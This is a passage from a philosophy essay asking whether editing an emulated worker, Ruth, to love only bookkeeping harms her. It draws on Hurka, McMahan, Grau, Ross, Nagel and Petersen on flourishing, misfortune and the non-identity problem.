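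Hurka attaches no importance to the exact numbers, but his model is awkward for anyone who pities Ruth. Suppose that on an ordinary day before the edit she finished a set of accounts and learned a song for the choir, each of which took two steps, and rang Miriam just to talk. Counting the steps, she achieved seven goals, worth 5 + 5 + 1 = 11 units. After the edit she still achieves seven goals in a day, but they all serve one client's annual accounts in the way that scores 17, so the edit has improved her day as far as structure goes.

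Friendship gets no special place in this scheme either. Hurka thinks goals involving other people have some added value because they extend further, but the payroll for three hundred firms involves more people than a choir does. He also counts a good conversation as an achievement, and admires Henry James's characters for conveying precise information without hurting anyone. Ruth could do the same in a tactful letter to a client who hasn't paid. The measures don't take account of what a goal is about, so a goal doesn't score higher just because it concerns Miriam rather than the ledgers.

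Variety gives (5) more support. Hurka considers an assembly-line worker who makes many movements to earn a day's pay. The work seems to have little worth in itself, largely because the movements are all the same, so Hurka proposes giving more weight to the number of different *kinds* of means. If only kinds counted, a goal that Ruth reached by six identical steps would be worth 2 units instead of 7. Four hundred nearly identical reconciliations a day would therefore be a poor use of a mind. But a bookkeeper's week might include a fraud, a bankruptcy and a client with disorganised receipts. On this measure, the problem is dull work, and devotion to an interesting job need not be bad.

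Hurka argues for these requirements up to a point. Pursuing extended and complex goals uses rational powers that other animals lack, and varied tasks demand more skills and planning. But someone has to decide which tasks count as different kinds. Hurka grants that the division of truths into kinds isn't simply a fact of nature and partly reflects the judgement that variety is better. Deciding whether a baker's and a dentist's accounts are of one kind or two seems to need a similar judgement, so the requirement of range is at least partly an assumption.

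Von Kriegstein objects more broadly that perfectionists get a plausible list of goods only by using such a list to shape their theory. They adjust their account of which capacities are central, or of what it means to exercise them well, until the results look right. This is reasonable for someone who already has grounds to accept a principle like (1), but the plausible results then give nobody else a reason to accept the principle. In Ruth's case, people disagree about which result looks right. A philosopher working for the company could adjust the theory until it favoured deep concentration on one subject, and that version might be no more arbitrary than the critic's.

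Bradford measures achievement by effort, which gives a different result. In an example of hers that Hurka discusses, a virtuoso effortlessly gives a flawless performance of a violin piece few others could play, and on her view it isn't an achievement for him. If the edit made bookkeeping effortless, Ruth's accounts would be less of an achievement than the ones she used to finish with a headache. Delight in the work doesn't always have this effect, since people often enjoy working hard. Hurka objects that the virtuoso's performance is surely valuable, and that Bradford's view makes it hard to see why anyone should improve a skill. He seems right, so a critic of the edit would do better not to rely on the loss of effort.

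The remaining possible standard is choice among goals. Hurka (2024) says a perfectionist can treat self-direction as a good in itself, or as part of achievement when people form their own life goals as well as realise them. Ruth pursues her goal superbly, but the company formed it for her.

How damaging that is depends on what self-direction requires. If it requires only that Ruth can step back from her delight and ask what it would be best to do, as Green's responsible agent can, she may meet it, since she may do this every New Year and choose the ledgers again. If it requires that nobody else shaped her goals, hardly anyone directs their own life. A more plausible requirement, between these two, is that a person has at least two ends that appeal to her, because someone who cares about only one thing has nothing to weigh it against. Ruth fails this requirement after the desire edit and after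 the capacity edit, and so does every worker in the copied line.

It is probably the best version of (5), but it goes beyond what the definition of a person implies. The company could also satisfy it without bringing back Miriam, just by giving Ruth a passion for chess problems and letting her decide how to divide her evenings.

Even if (5) is true, (6) needs one more assumption. Von Kriegstein notes that Hurka gave up pure perfectionism and now counts pleasure as a separate good. On this view, Ruth's delight could make up for some of the narrowness of her life, and she might be doing badly as a reasoner without doing badly overall.

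### Petersen's two replies

Petersen (2016), in *Is it good for them too?*, answers a similar objection about intelligent robots designed for sex. The objection, which Petersen traces to Aristotle, is that a person's well-being has to include reflection and intellectual contemplation, so a person who lived only to provide sex would be wasting their mind.

One reply is that such a robot could use all its higher faculties within its task. It might write poetry, do rigorous research on human sexuality, and become an expert in psychology, anatomy or interior design. Ruth, too, could study the history of fraud, invent better ways of tracing errors and help clients to save failing businesses. This is a good answer to anyone who infers a narrow mind from a narrow job, and it fits Hurka's view, since a single goal served by many different activities scores well on his measures.

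But the reply only describes how such a life could go. Petersen expects demand for robots with rich intellectual lives because customers will want their companionship. The bookkeeping company's clients want their accounts by Friday, and if it sells four hundred reconciliations a day, it has no reason to give Ruth an afternoon to study the history of fraud. The reply also doesn't address choice among ends, because everything Ruth learned would still serve the bookkeeping.

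Petersen also suggests that a maker could avoid the objection by designing a robot with less cognitive potential, perhaps with a mind like a dog's. This works for a robot built from scratch, because it wouldn't waste its life by never reading philosophy any more than a dog does. But Petersen here grants, at least for the sake of argument, that a person who did nothing but the task would be living badly. Since the simpler robot wouldn't be a person, the reply doesn't support the claim that a person who wants only her work can flourish.

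It would also be hard to apply to bookkeeping. A simple program can add up columns, but noticing that an invoice looks forged takes a good deal of intelligence. The company might therefore leave Ruth's intelligence alone and try to remove only her ability to question what she wants.

### Whether "person" names a kind or an ability

Petersen notes that, for many philosophers, being a person requires the ability to reflect on and reconsider one's desires. By that definition, Ruth would no longer be a person after the selective edit, although she would still be a brilliant bookkeeper. Whether this changes the standard by which her flourishing is judged depends on what kind of word "person" is.

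Petersen explains in a note that "human" traditionally refers to a species, while "person" refers to beings with certain higher cognitive abilities. E.T. could be a person without being human, and someone in a persistent vegetative state is human but no longer a person. On this usage, "person" works rather like "pianist". Someone who loses her hands stops being a pianist, and nobody still judges her life by how well she plays. If the standard for persons works the same way, it still applies after the three edits in the example, but an edit that removed the ability to reflect would remove the standard too.

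The company would then benefit from being thorough, as it did on Moosavi's account. Dorsey accepts that a being's abilities can determine which standard applies to it. Infants, and people whose cognitive impairments prevent them from valuing anything, belong to some other category, and Dorsey thinks it would be odd to judge an infant as an adult valuer. This is convincing for infants, but less so for an adult whom a company has deliberately made unable to value anything.

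"Person" might instead work like "goat" and name a kind whose members normally reason. A member who couldn't reason would still be a person, though a damaged one, just as a goat that can't walk is still a goat. No edit could then remove the standard simply by removing an ability. But Ruth would have to be a person because of something other than her present abilities. If that is her origin, a line of workers copied from her after the selective edit might consist entirely of damaged persons, none of whom had ever been able to reflect. If it is her life form, the critic is relying on Foot and Thompson again and has to show that Ruth still has the human life form. Either way, the dispute about kinds returns, and a standard for persons was appealing because it seemed to avoid that dispute.

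### Rational beings that live differently

Dorsey's Neanderthal example gives good reason to think that species alone doesn't matter, but it doesn't establish that the ability to reason is enough to give two beings the same goods. The Neanderthals need much the same things as their neighbours, but they also hardly differ from them except in species. They form long friendships and live in the same society.

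A harder case is a species of intelligent octopus whose members hatch alone and meet only to mate. Suppose they study the currents, build elaborate dens, and sometimes give up one project for another that seems more worthwhile. They might meet every requirement of depth, range and choice that a perfectionist could reasonably set, and it is hard to see why they would also need friends to flourish.

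Foot and Thompson would expect the octopuses, like Thompson's Martians, to have a standard of their own. Hacker-Wright (2021) interprets Foot as tying ethical judgement to our understanding of ourselves as "a sort of rational animal". If that is right, the sort of animal matters as well as its rationality. Human beings reason about how to live as creatures that grow up in families and depend on each other, which is partly why friendship belongs to their good. For Ruth to need friends, she would have to be the same sort of rational animal as Miriam, not just able to reason.

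Other defenders of this kind of theory take a more Kantian approach and look for standards that anyone must accept to act at all. Such standards would apply to people, octopuses and emulations. They might well forbid Ruth to cheat a client or to pursue plans that defeat each other, but they seem too general to require her to take part in a choir.

One could argue for including friendship in the standard for persons on the grounds that people need company to reason well, because they are bad at noticing their own mistakes. This argument may apply more to Ruth than to the octopuses, because an engineer chose what delights her and she has no independent check on it. Miriam, who remembers what Ruth used to be like, is well placed to ask whether Ruth really wants another year of nothing but ledgers. But a frank colleague could ask the same question, and Ruth could learn from the conversation without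 enjoying it.

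## Whether the edit was a loss to the one edited

Ruth had friends until the company took away her ability to enjoy them. That could be a loss to her whatever standard applies to her now, even if no standard for persons requires her to have friends. Similarly, someone who moves from a large house to a small one has lost space, even if the new house is excellent for its size.

### Three ways to score the capacity edit

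Suppose we could score the welfare in a life on a single scale. The figures here are invented. Before the capacity edit, Ruth's life scores 60. The best life open to someone with her abilities would score 80, which is also the most an ordinary human being can reach. After the edit, her life scores 38, because her delight in the ledgers makes up for only part of what she has lost. The best life now open to her would score 40.

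| Measure | Before | After | What it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 60 | 38 | How much good is there in her life? |
| Share of her own range | 60 ÷ 80 = 75% | 38 ÷ 40 = 95% | How much of the good now open to her does she get? |
| Share of the human maximum | 60 ÷ 80 = 75% | 38 ÷ 80 = 47.5% | How close is she to the best human life? |

The 95% that the company would presumably quote is accurate, but Ruth's share of her own range went up only because the company halved the range. If it cut the best life open to her to 10 and gave her all 10, her share would reach 100%. The share can also fall when nothing bad has happened. If the engineers gave the original Ruth new abilities that doubled her range to 160, and her life stayed at 60, her share would drop to 37.5%.

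The desire edit doesn't produce this conflict. If it also left her at 38, she could still reach 80, so she would have 47.5% of both her own range and the human maximum.

Someone might object that using a single scale assumes what needs to be shown. If welfare is living well by one's own standard, the edit raised Ruth's welfare from 75 to 95 and she lost nothing. But then turning a moderately happy woman into a thoroughly contented dog would also benefit her. Jeff McMahan says in *Radical Cognitive Limitation* that most of us would not trade years of ordinary life for any number of years of contentment without our higher mental capacities. If he is right, most people already compare different sorts of lives on something like a common scale.

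### When a low level is a misfortune

A contented dog has a much lower level of well-being than most people, but hardly anyone thinks it is badly off. In *Cognitive Disability, Misfortune, and Justice* (1996), McMahan uses this example to distinguish an individual's level of well-being from its "fortune", which is how well off it is by some standard. He was asking whether justice requires special compensation for people born with very severe cognitive impairments, and his conclusions about them are controversial. Those conclusions don't carry over to Ruth, because she reasons as well as ever, but her level of well-being is also low by one standard and high by another.

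We usually judge whether an individual is unfortunate by the standard of its species. McMahan states this view as the Species Norm Account, on which a being is unfortunate if its well-being is far below the higher levels that the abilities characteristic of its species make possible. He refers to abilities because the species' average at the time can't be the right standard. There have been periods when nearly everyone's life was wretched, and we want to be able to say that nearly everyone was unfortunate then.

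If Ruth is still human, this account uses the 47.5% and counts her as unfortunate. It also counts every worker in the copied line as unfortunate, if they are human too, because the judgment does not depend on what an individual used to have.

### The superchimp

In one of McMahan's two main cases against the Species Norm Account, scientists engineer a chimpanzee to have the cognitive and emotional capacities of a normal ten-year-old child. After it has used them for some years, brain damage reduces it to the level of an ordinary chimpanzee, and it lives contentedly among other chimpanzees. It is now no more unfortunate than they are by the norm for its species. McMahan thinks it is clearly in an unfortunate state, just as a human being would be after a comparable loss. He adds a version in which the animal keeps its capacities but somebody keeps it permanently drugged, so that its mental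 life is that of an ordinary chimpanzee.

People can also decline from exceptional ability to ordinary ability. *Moving through capacity space* (Evans, Reynolds and Johnson, 2020) describes a member of the special forces who leaves the service, drops to normal fitness and may experience the change as disabling.

The superchimp falls to the norm for its species, while Ruth falls below hers. Judging her by the species norm therefore gives a plausible result, but perhaps for the wrong reason. Suppose the engineers had first given her a gift for friendship far beyond anything human, let her enjoy it for five years, and then returned her to normal. Nothing would be wrong by the species norm, although she might have lost more than most people ever have.

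In McMahan's other case, the superchimp's intelligence is heritable. Chimpanzees are nearly extinct, and the clever ones interbreed with the rest until most chimpanzees are clever. If fortune is judged by what is normal for the species, the ordinary chimpanzees have become unfortunate without anything happening to them. McMahan considers this absurd. He also rejects the reply that the clever chimpanzees would be a new species. If a large heritable improvement can create a new species, he argues, so can an equally large heritable impairment, and some human beings would then not be human.

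The copied line allows the same move in the other direction. If the workers count as human and come to outnumber everyone else, the best life that typical human abilities make possible might fall to 40. Miriam, whose life also scores 60, would then have 150% of the norm, although nothing about her had changed.

Michael Thompson would not accept this, because his natural histories don't depend on numbers. McMahan objects to such a norm for a different reason. In the later paper, he argues that high mental capacities are only statistically part of human nature, since some human beings have never had them. Anyone who says that humans are nevertheless *supposed* to have them is making a judgement of value. He points out that nobody would say a person had failed to realise human nature by lacking a bad trait that nearly everyone else has. Foot could accept that her standard is evaluative, since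 she requires the ends in a natural history to be good. But then she can't use the human norm as independent evidence that losing friendship was bad for Ruth, because she needed a view about the good of friendship to arrive at that norm.

### What an individual could have had

McMahan proposes to judge each individual by its own nature instead, but the standard can't be its present abilities. He imagines that Bertrand Russell has a stroke that leaves him with the well-being of a contented dog. Russell might be doing very well for someone with the abilities he has left, but he is plainly in a terrible condition. McMahan is rejecting figures like the 95% in Ruth's case.

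He next considers the peak abilities an individual has had. By this standard Ruth scores 38 out of 80, or 47.5%, the same as under the species norm, though the 80 now comes from her own past. The two standards give different results when people with different peaks end up in the same condition. McMahan compares Russell with a much duller man who has the same stroke, and thinks the result is worse for Russell. Similarly, suppose the company scans a clerk who never cared much for being with other people, and whose life scored 45 out of a possible 50. The same edit leaves him with 38 out of 40. He has lost 7 points, compared with Ruth's 22, and has 76% of what he could once have had, whereas the species norm puts them both at 47.5%.

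McMahan's Native Potential Account compares a being's well-being with what would be possible given the highest capacities it has ever had or natively had the potential to develop. He includes potential because of cases like a baby who suffers brain damage and never develops further. The baby never had the abilities it has lost the chance to develop, so peak ability is the wrong measure for it. He adjusts the account to reflect that losing an ability is worse than losing only the potential for it, and that a healthy baby isn't unfortunate for having potential it hasn't had time to realise.

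On this account, Ruth differs from the workers in the copied line because she lost the ability to enjoy friends. A worker never had that ability, and nothing in the mind it starts with would develop into it. The worker gets 38 of the 40 points that were ever open to it, so it counts as well off even though its days are just like Ruth's.

McMahan admits that this sort of verdict can seem arbitrary, as when we pity only the first of two babies in neighbouring cots, one with brain damage and one born with an equally severe impairment. He replies that we may be forgetting their histories. If surgeons could either repair the damaged brain or enlarge the other one, but not both, he thinks the repair would be more important.

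We can try the same test on Ruth and a worker running on the next machine. An engineer has time to give only one of them the ability to enjoy friends. There is some reason to choose Ruth, since the company would be giving back what it took from her. But the two have the same memories, and either would wake up wanting to ring Miriam. The preference for Ruth seems to have more to do with returning what was taken than with which of them is worse off.

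### Grau on two kinds of deprivation

A defender of species comparisons can accept that other comparisons matter too. Grau (2015), in *McMahan on Speciesism and Deprivation*, argues that a being can be deprived in two ways, by falling short of what is normal for its kind and by falling short of what is possible for it as an individual. After its accident, the superchimp is deprived only in the individual sense. A child who suffered the same loss would be deprived in both senses, so Grau argues that it isn't arbitrary to think the child's case is different.

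Grau also accepts the result that McMahan finds absurd. Suppose human beings become far more intelligent through genetic manipulation, and a child is then born with what is now ordinary intelligence. It seems natural to say that this child suffers a tragic deprivation. Grau thinks we would resist saying so only if we had come to regard the others as "Superhumans", a different kind from the child. He adds that they could be a different kind in this sense without being a separate biological species.

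McMahan's own work gives Grau some support. In the 1996 paper, McMahan agrees that you would be unfortunate if you woke up to find that everyone else's mind had improved overnight, partly because you measure yourself against them. In his 2002 book *The Ethics of Killing*, where he calls his view the Intrinsic Potential Account, he allows comparisons with a person's nation, social class or peers. Grau asks why McMahan should then exclude comparisons with the species.

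McMahan answers that these comparisons depend on which group people identify with, so colonists on a distant planet might not mind if only the people on Earth improved. But that makes the comparisons a poor test for an edited mind, because an engineer can change whom Ruth identifies with. If she once compared her life with Miriam's and now compares it only with other bookkeepers', the company has removed one source of misfortune without giving her anything.

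On Grau's view, Ruth is deprived in both ways if she is still human. A worker in the copied line is deprived only by comparison with its kind, and only if its kind is human. Grau is inclined to think that the two deprivations add up, which would make Ruth worse off than the worker while still allowing us to pity the worker. That seems closer than McMahan's verdict to what most people would say about the pair. But the judgment about the worker depends entirely on whether the worker is human, which is as uncertain as anything in the dispute.

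### Ross on both accounts

Ross (2020) thinks that neither account works. In *Five Misguided Attempts to Defend Speciesism*, Ross requires an account to deal sensibly with the superchimps and to explain why a severely impaired human being is unfortunate for not being a person while a dog is not. The species norm fails the first requirement, and McMahan's own account fails the second.

Eva Kittay, a philosopher who defends the species norm, compares a cougar with a man whom a drug has made just as fast. Both then lose that speed. The man can now enter ordinary races, while the cougar can't hunt and will starve. Kittay thinks we need to mention their species to explain the difference. Ross replies that we need only mention what the cougar uses its speed for. A cougar in a zoo belongs to the same species and would lose much less.

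That reply doesn't help the company, even though it has arranged Ruth's surroundings so that she needs friends for very little. Speed is mainly a means for the cougar to get food, but Ruth didn't see Miriam at weekends in order to get something else. An office that supplies everything else therefore doesn't make up for losing Miriam.

Ross also adapts an example of Shelly Kagan's to show that a species norm can give strange results. Explorers discover a large population of dogs on Mars that are persons. By the species norm, all the dogs on Earth are now unfortunate. A week later, a germ the explorers brought wipes out the Martian dogs, and the dogs on Earth are fortunate again, although their own lives have hardly changed.

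Ross argues against McMahan that nobody can draw the line between potential that an individual has in itself and potential that comes from outside. An acorn needs water and sunlight to become an oak, but we still say it has the potential to become one. Gene therapy also works on what is already there, so it isn't obvious why a chimpanzee that could receive the therapy lacks the potential to become a superchimp. McMahan admits he has no solution. He says that if eye transplants were routine, we would happily describe some people born blind as having the potential for sight.

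The problem is worse for emulations, because a missing ability is so easy to restore. If the company keeps the original scan and can copy Ruth's ability to enjoy friends into any worker in a few minutes, the procedure is as routine as McMahan's eye transplants. A worker then arguably has the potential for friendship, and so would be unfortunate. But if the company deletes the scan on Friday, a worker started on Saturday has no such potential. The worker started on Thursday would be badly off and the one started on Saturday would not, although they have identical minds and work in the same virtual office.

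Ross also objects that McMahan's verdicts are no use for deciding whom to help. Doran Smolkin describes Connor, who was born with a severe cognitive impairment and gets nearly everything out of life that he can, and Abigail, who has above-average abilities and wastes many of them but is still much better off than he is. By McMahan's account, Connor is fortunate and Abigail is not. McMahan can reply that we shouldn't compare people with such different capacities. Ross likens this to a health service that decides who is poor by comparing people's incomes only with their neighbours'. Raquel earns £9,000 a year, which is more than most people in her postcode, and Derek earns £90,000, which is less than most people in his. The service couldn't identify Raquel as the poorer of the two.

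This is a serious objection to relying on the 95%. The company has moved Ruth to a cheaper postcode and cut her pay, and it now points out that she is well paid for the area. To find out whether she lost by the move, we have to compare her old salary with her new one.

### The life she had

Nagel (1970), in *Death*, gives the best-known reply to the view that a fall from 60 to 38 is nobody's loss if the person it happened to doesn't mind. His example is an intelligent adult whom a brain injury reduces to the condition of a contented infant, with a custodian to satisfy his few remaining desires. Nagel forcefully states the case against pitying him. According to that case, happiness for such a creature is "a full stomach and a dry diaper", and the man was in the same condition at three months old, except that he was smaller, when nobody pitied him.

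Nagel answers that we shouldn't look for the misfortune in the injured man's present state alone. Many things are good or bad for people because of their history and their possibilities, which we can't detect by examining their state at a particular moment. For example, someone might cheerfully waste his life trying to communicate with asparagus plants. If we consider the person the injured man was and the person he could be now, his loss is obvious, and we can recognize it without claiming that he is doing badly for an infant.

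Even if everything the company says about the new standard is true, and Ruth flourishes by it, she has still lost her weekends with Miriam. We find the loss by comparing her life with the one she would otherwise be leading. If each score is for a year of life, and she would have stayed at 60, then she loses 220 points over ten years of bookkeeping.

The company could try to deny that she would have gone on at 60. Nagel thinks we have to set some limit on how possible an alternative must be before missing it counts as a misfortune. Blindness isn't a misfortune for a mole, and he notes that people generally find Keats's death in his twenties tragic but not Tolstoy's at 82. The company might say that it would never have paid to run an emulation that wanted its weekends free, and that it would have deleted her without the edit, so the edit gave her 38 points a year that she would not have had.

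If that is true, the edit was better for Ruth than what would otherwise have happened. But Ruth differs from a mole, which can't see because of what moles are. She could enjoy her friends on the morning the company edited her, and she would have had another weekend if the company had been willing to pay for it. She can reasonably complain about that instead, and the complaint would be about the same 22 points.

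### Whether Ruth survives the edit

A loss must be a loss to someone, and an editor might say that the woman who liked choirs no longer exists. Nagel himself remarks that there is some doubt whether the injured man still exists.

The capacity edit probably doesn't replace Ruth with a different person, because it leaves her memory, intelligence and skills alone. Severe depression can also take away someone's pleasure in other people, and we don't conclude that the patient has died and been replaced.

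Even if the edit did end Ruth's life, that would not cancel the loss. Nagel uses the injured man to explain how death can be bad for the person who dies. The person who was alive before loses the rest of her life, so Ruth would lose all 60 points a year, not 22. A new being would have the 38 points, and would have lost nothing because it never had anything else. This would help the company on the question of the standard, since the new being has no past of its own to fall short of. But the company would have ended Ruth's life to get a contented bookkeeper, which is hardly better than making her life worse.

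Someone may also survive an edit but have a weaker stake in her future. McMahan imagines a treatment that would give normal mental abilities to an adult who has always had radically limited ones. He thinks the adult would survive, but that the break in mental life would be so great that we would have little reason to give the treatment for that individual's own sake, even though it would greatly improve the life as a whole. If a big enough break weakens someone's stake in a better future, it presumably weakens her stake in any other future too.

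We can put this roughly in figures. Let *s* be the strength of Ruth's stake in the life that follows the edit, from 1 if it is fully hers to 0 if it belongs to somebody else. Her yearly loss, from where she stands before the edit, is then

60 − 38*s*

This is 22 when *s* is 1, 41 when *s* is a half, and 60 when *s* is 0. McMahan gives no such formula, and probably no one could measure *s*. But this formula has an advantage over the one in which friendship mattered less as Ruth's capacity for it shrank. Under that formula, past a certain point, the engineers raised her score by taking more of that capacity away. Under this one, a more thorough edit that weakens her stake without improving the later life can only increase what she loses.

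### A mind that starts out that way

Nobody loses anything when a mind begins with the desires it has. Petersen makes the point with an imaginary machine called the Person-o-Matic, which produces artificial people. One button makes a person who loves doing laundry, and another makes a person who loves sculpting. Even if the sculptor's life would be more fulfilling, pushing the laundry button doesn't harm the person who loves laundry, because there was nobody to harm beforehand and the other button would have produced somebody else.

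Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. An act can seem wrong because it leads to a worse life than an alternative would have, even though it isn't worse for anyone. The person with the worse life would not otherwise have existed. Petersen gives the example of the miller's daughter, who promises Rumpelstiltskin her first child. Without the promise she would never have married the king, and that child would never have been born.

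One could reply that the robot's *body* loses by getting the worse set of desires, since the same body could have been given either set. Petersen objects that, by the same reasoning, taking the body apart before anyone had programmed it would also harm it.

Petersen argues that an act can be wrong because it produces less well-being than the alternative, even if it harms nobody. It might therefore be wrong to make the launderer *instead of* the sculptor, but it would be permissible to make the launderer *as well as* the sculptor, because that only adds a worthwhile life to the world. Mark Walker objects that this is like offering someone a choice between one punch in the face and two without checking whether they could avoid being punched at all. Petersen replies that a life worth living is more like a kiss, and it would be foolish to refuse one kiss because there might have been two. If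 we were allowed to create only the best possible lives, hardly anyone could have children.

Petersen says that brainwashing a robot that began with human-like desires would thwart those desires, "and so it would be wrong". The same reason applies to Ruth, who never asked for the edit, so none of this defends what the company did to her.

The copied line is easier to defend. Starting a thousand workers at 38 points each adds 38,000 points a year, and no worker has lost the other 22. But the company has the unedited scan on file. If it could have started a thousand unedited copies and given them evenings off, they could have added 60,000 points a year, so by Petersen's principle it might have been wrong to start the edited ones instead. The company will say its choice was between edited workers and none. That would be more convincing if the work required the edit, but Ruth was already good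 at her job before she was edited.

This also depends on the stipulation that each worker is a new individual. If a copy continues the life of the person copied, every worker is in some sense Ruth and has lost Miriam, and the company causes that loss again each time it starts another worker.

### Editing the file before anyone wakes up

Since a mind that starts out edited has lost nothing, the company could try to avoid the problem by changing when it makes the edit. If it runs Ruth for a morning and edits her at lunchtime, someone who could enjoy her friends at eleven o'clock can't at two. If it edits the scan before starting it, the emulation that wakes up has never been able to enjoy a friend. By McMahan's account, only the emulation that ran for a morning would be unfortunate, but a few hours seems too small a difference to decide that.

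Pausing Ruth before the edit would make no difference. If the company runs her for a morning, stops her overnight and edits her before she wakes, it has altered someone who already exists, as a surgeon does with a patient under anaesthetic. Nagel notes that people can regard being frozen for three hundred years as an interruption in their present life, so a night on a hard disk should also count as an interruption in hers.

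An edit to a scan that has never been run is harder to classify. If an emulation continues the life of the person scanned, the file is Ruth between two periods of consciousness, and editing it takes as much from her as editing her while she was conscious would. If an emulation is a new being, the file contains nobody who could lose anything. The woman who was scanned may still be alive and going to choir practice. She could object to the company's using her memories to make a bookkeeper who recognises Miriam and feels nothing, but she could not say that the edit made the bookkeeper less happy, because the bookkeeper did not exist before it.
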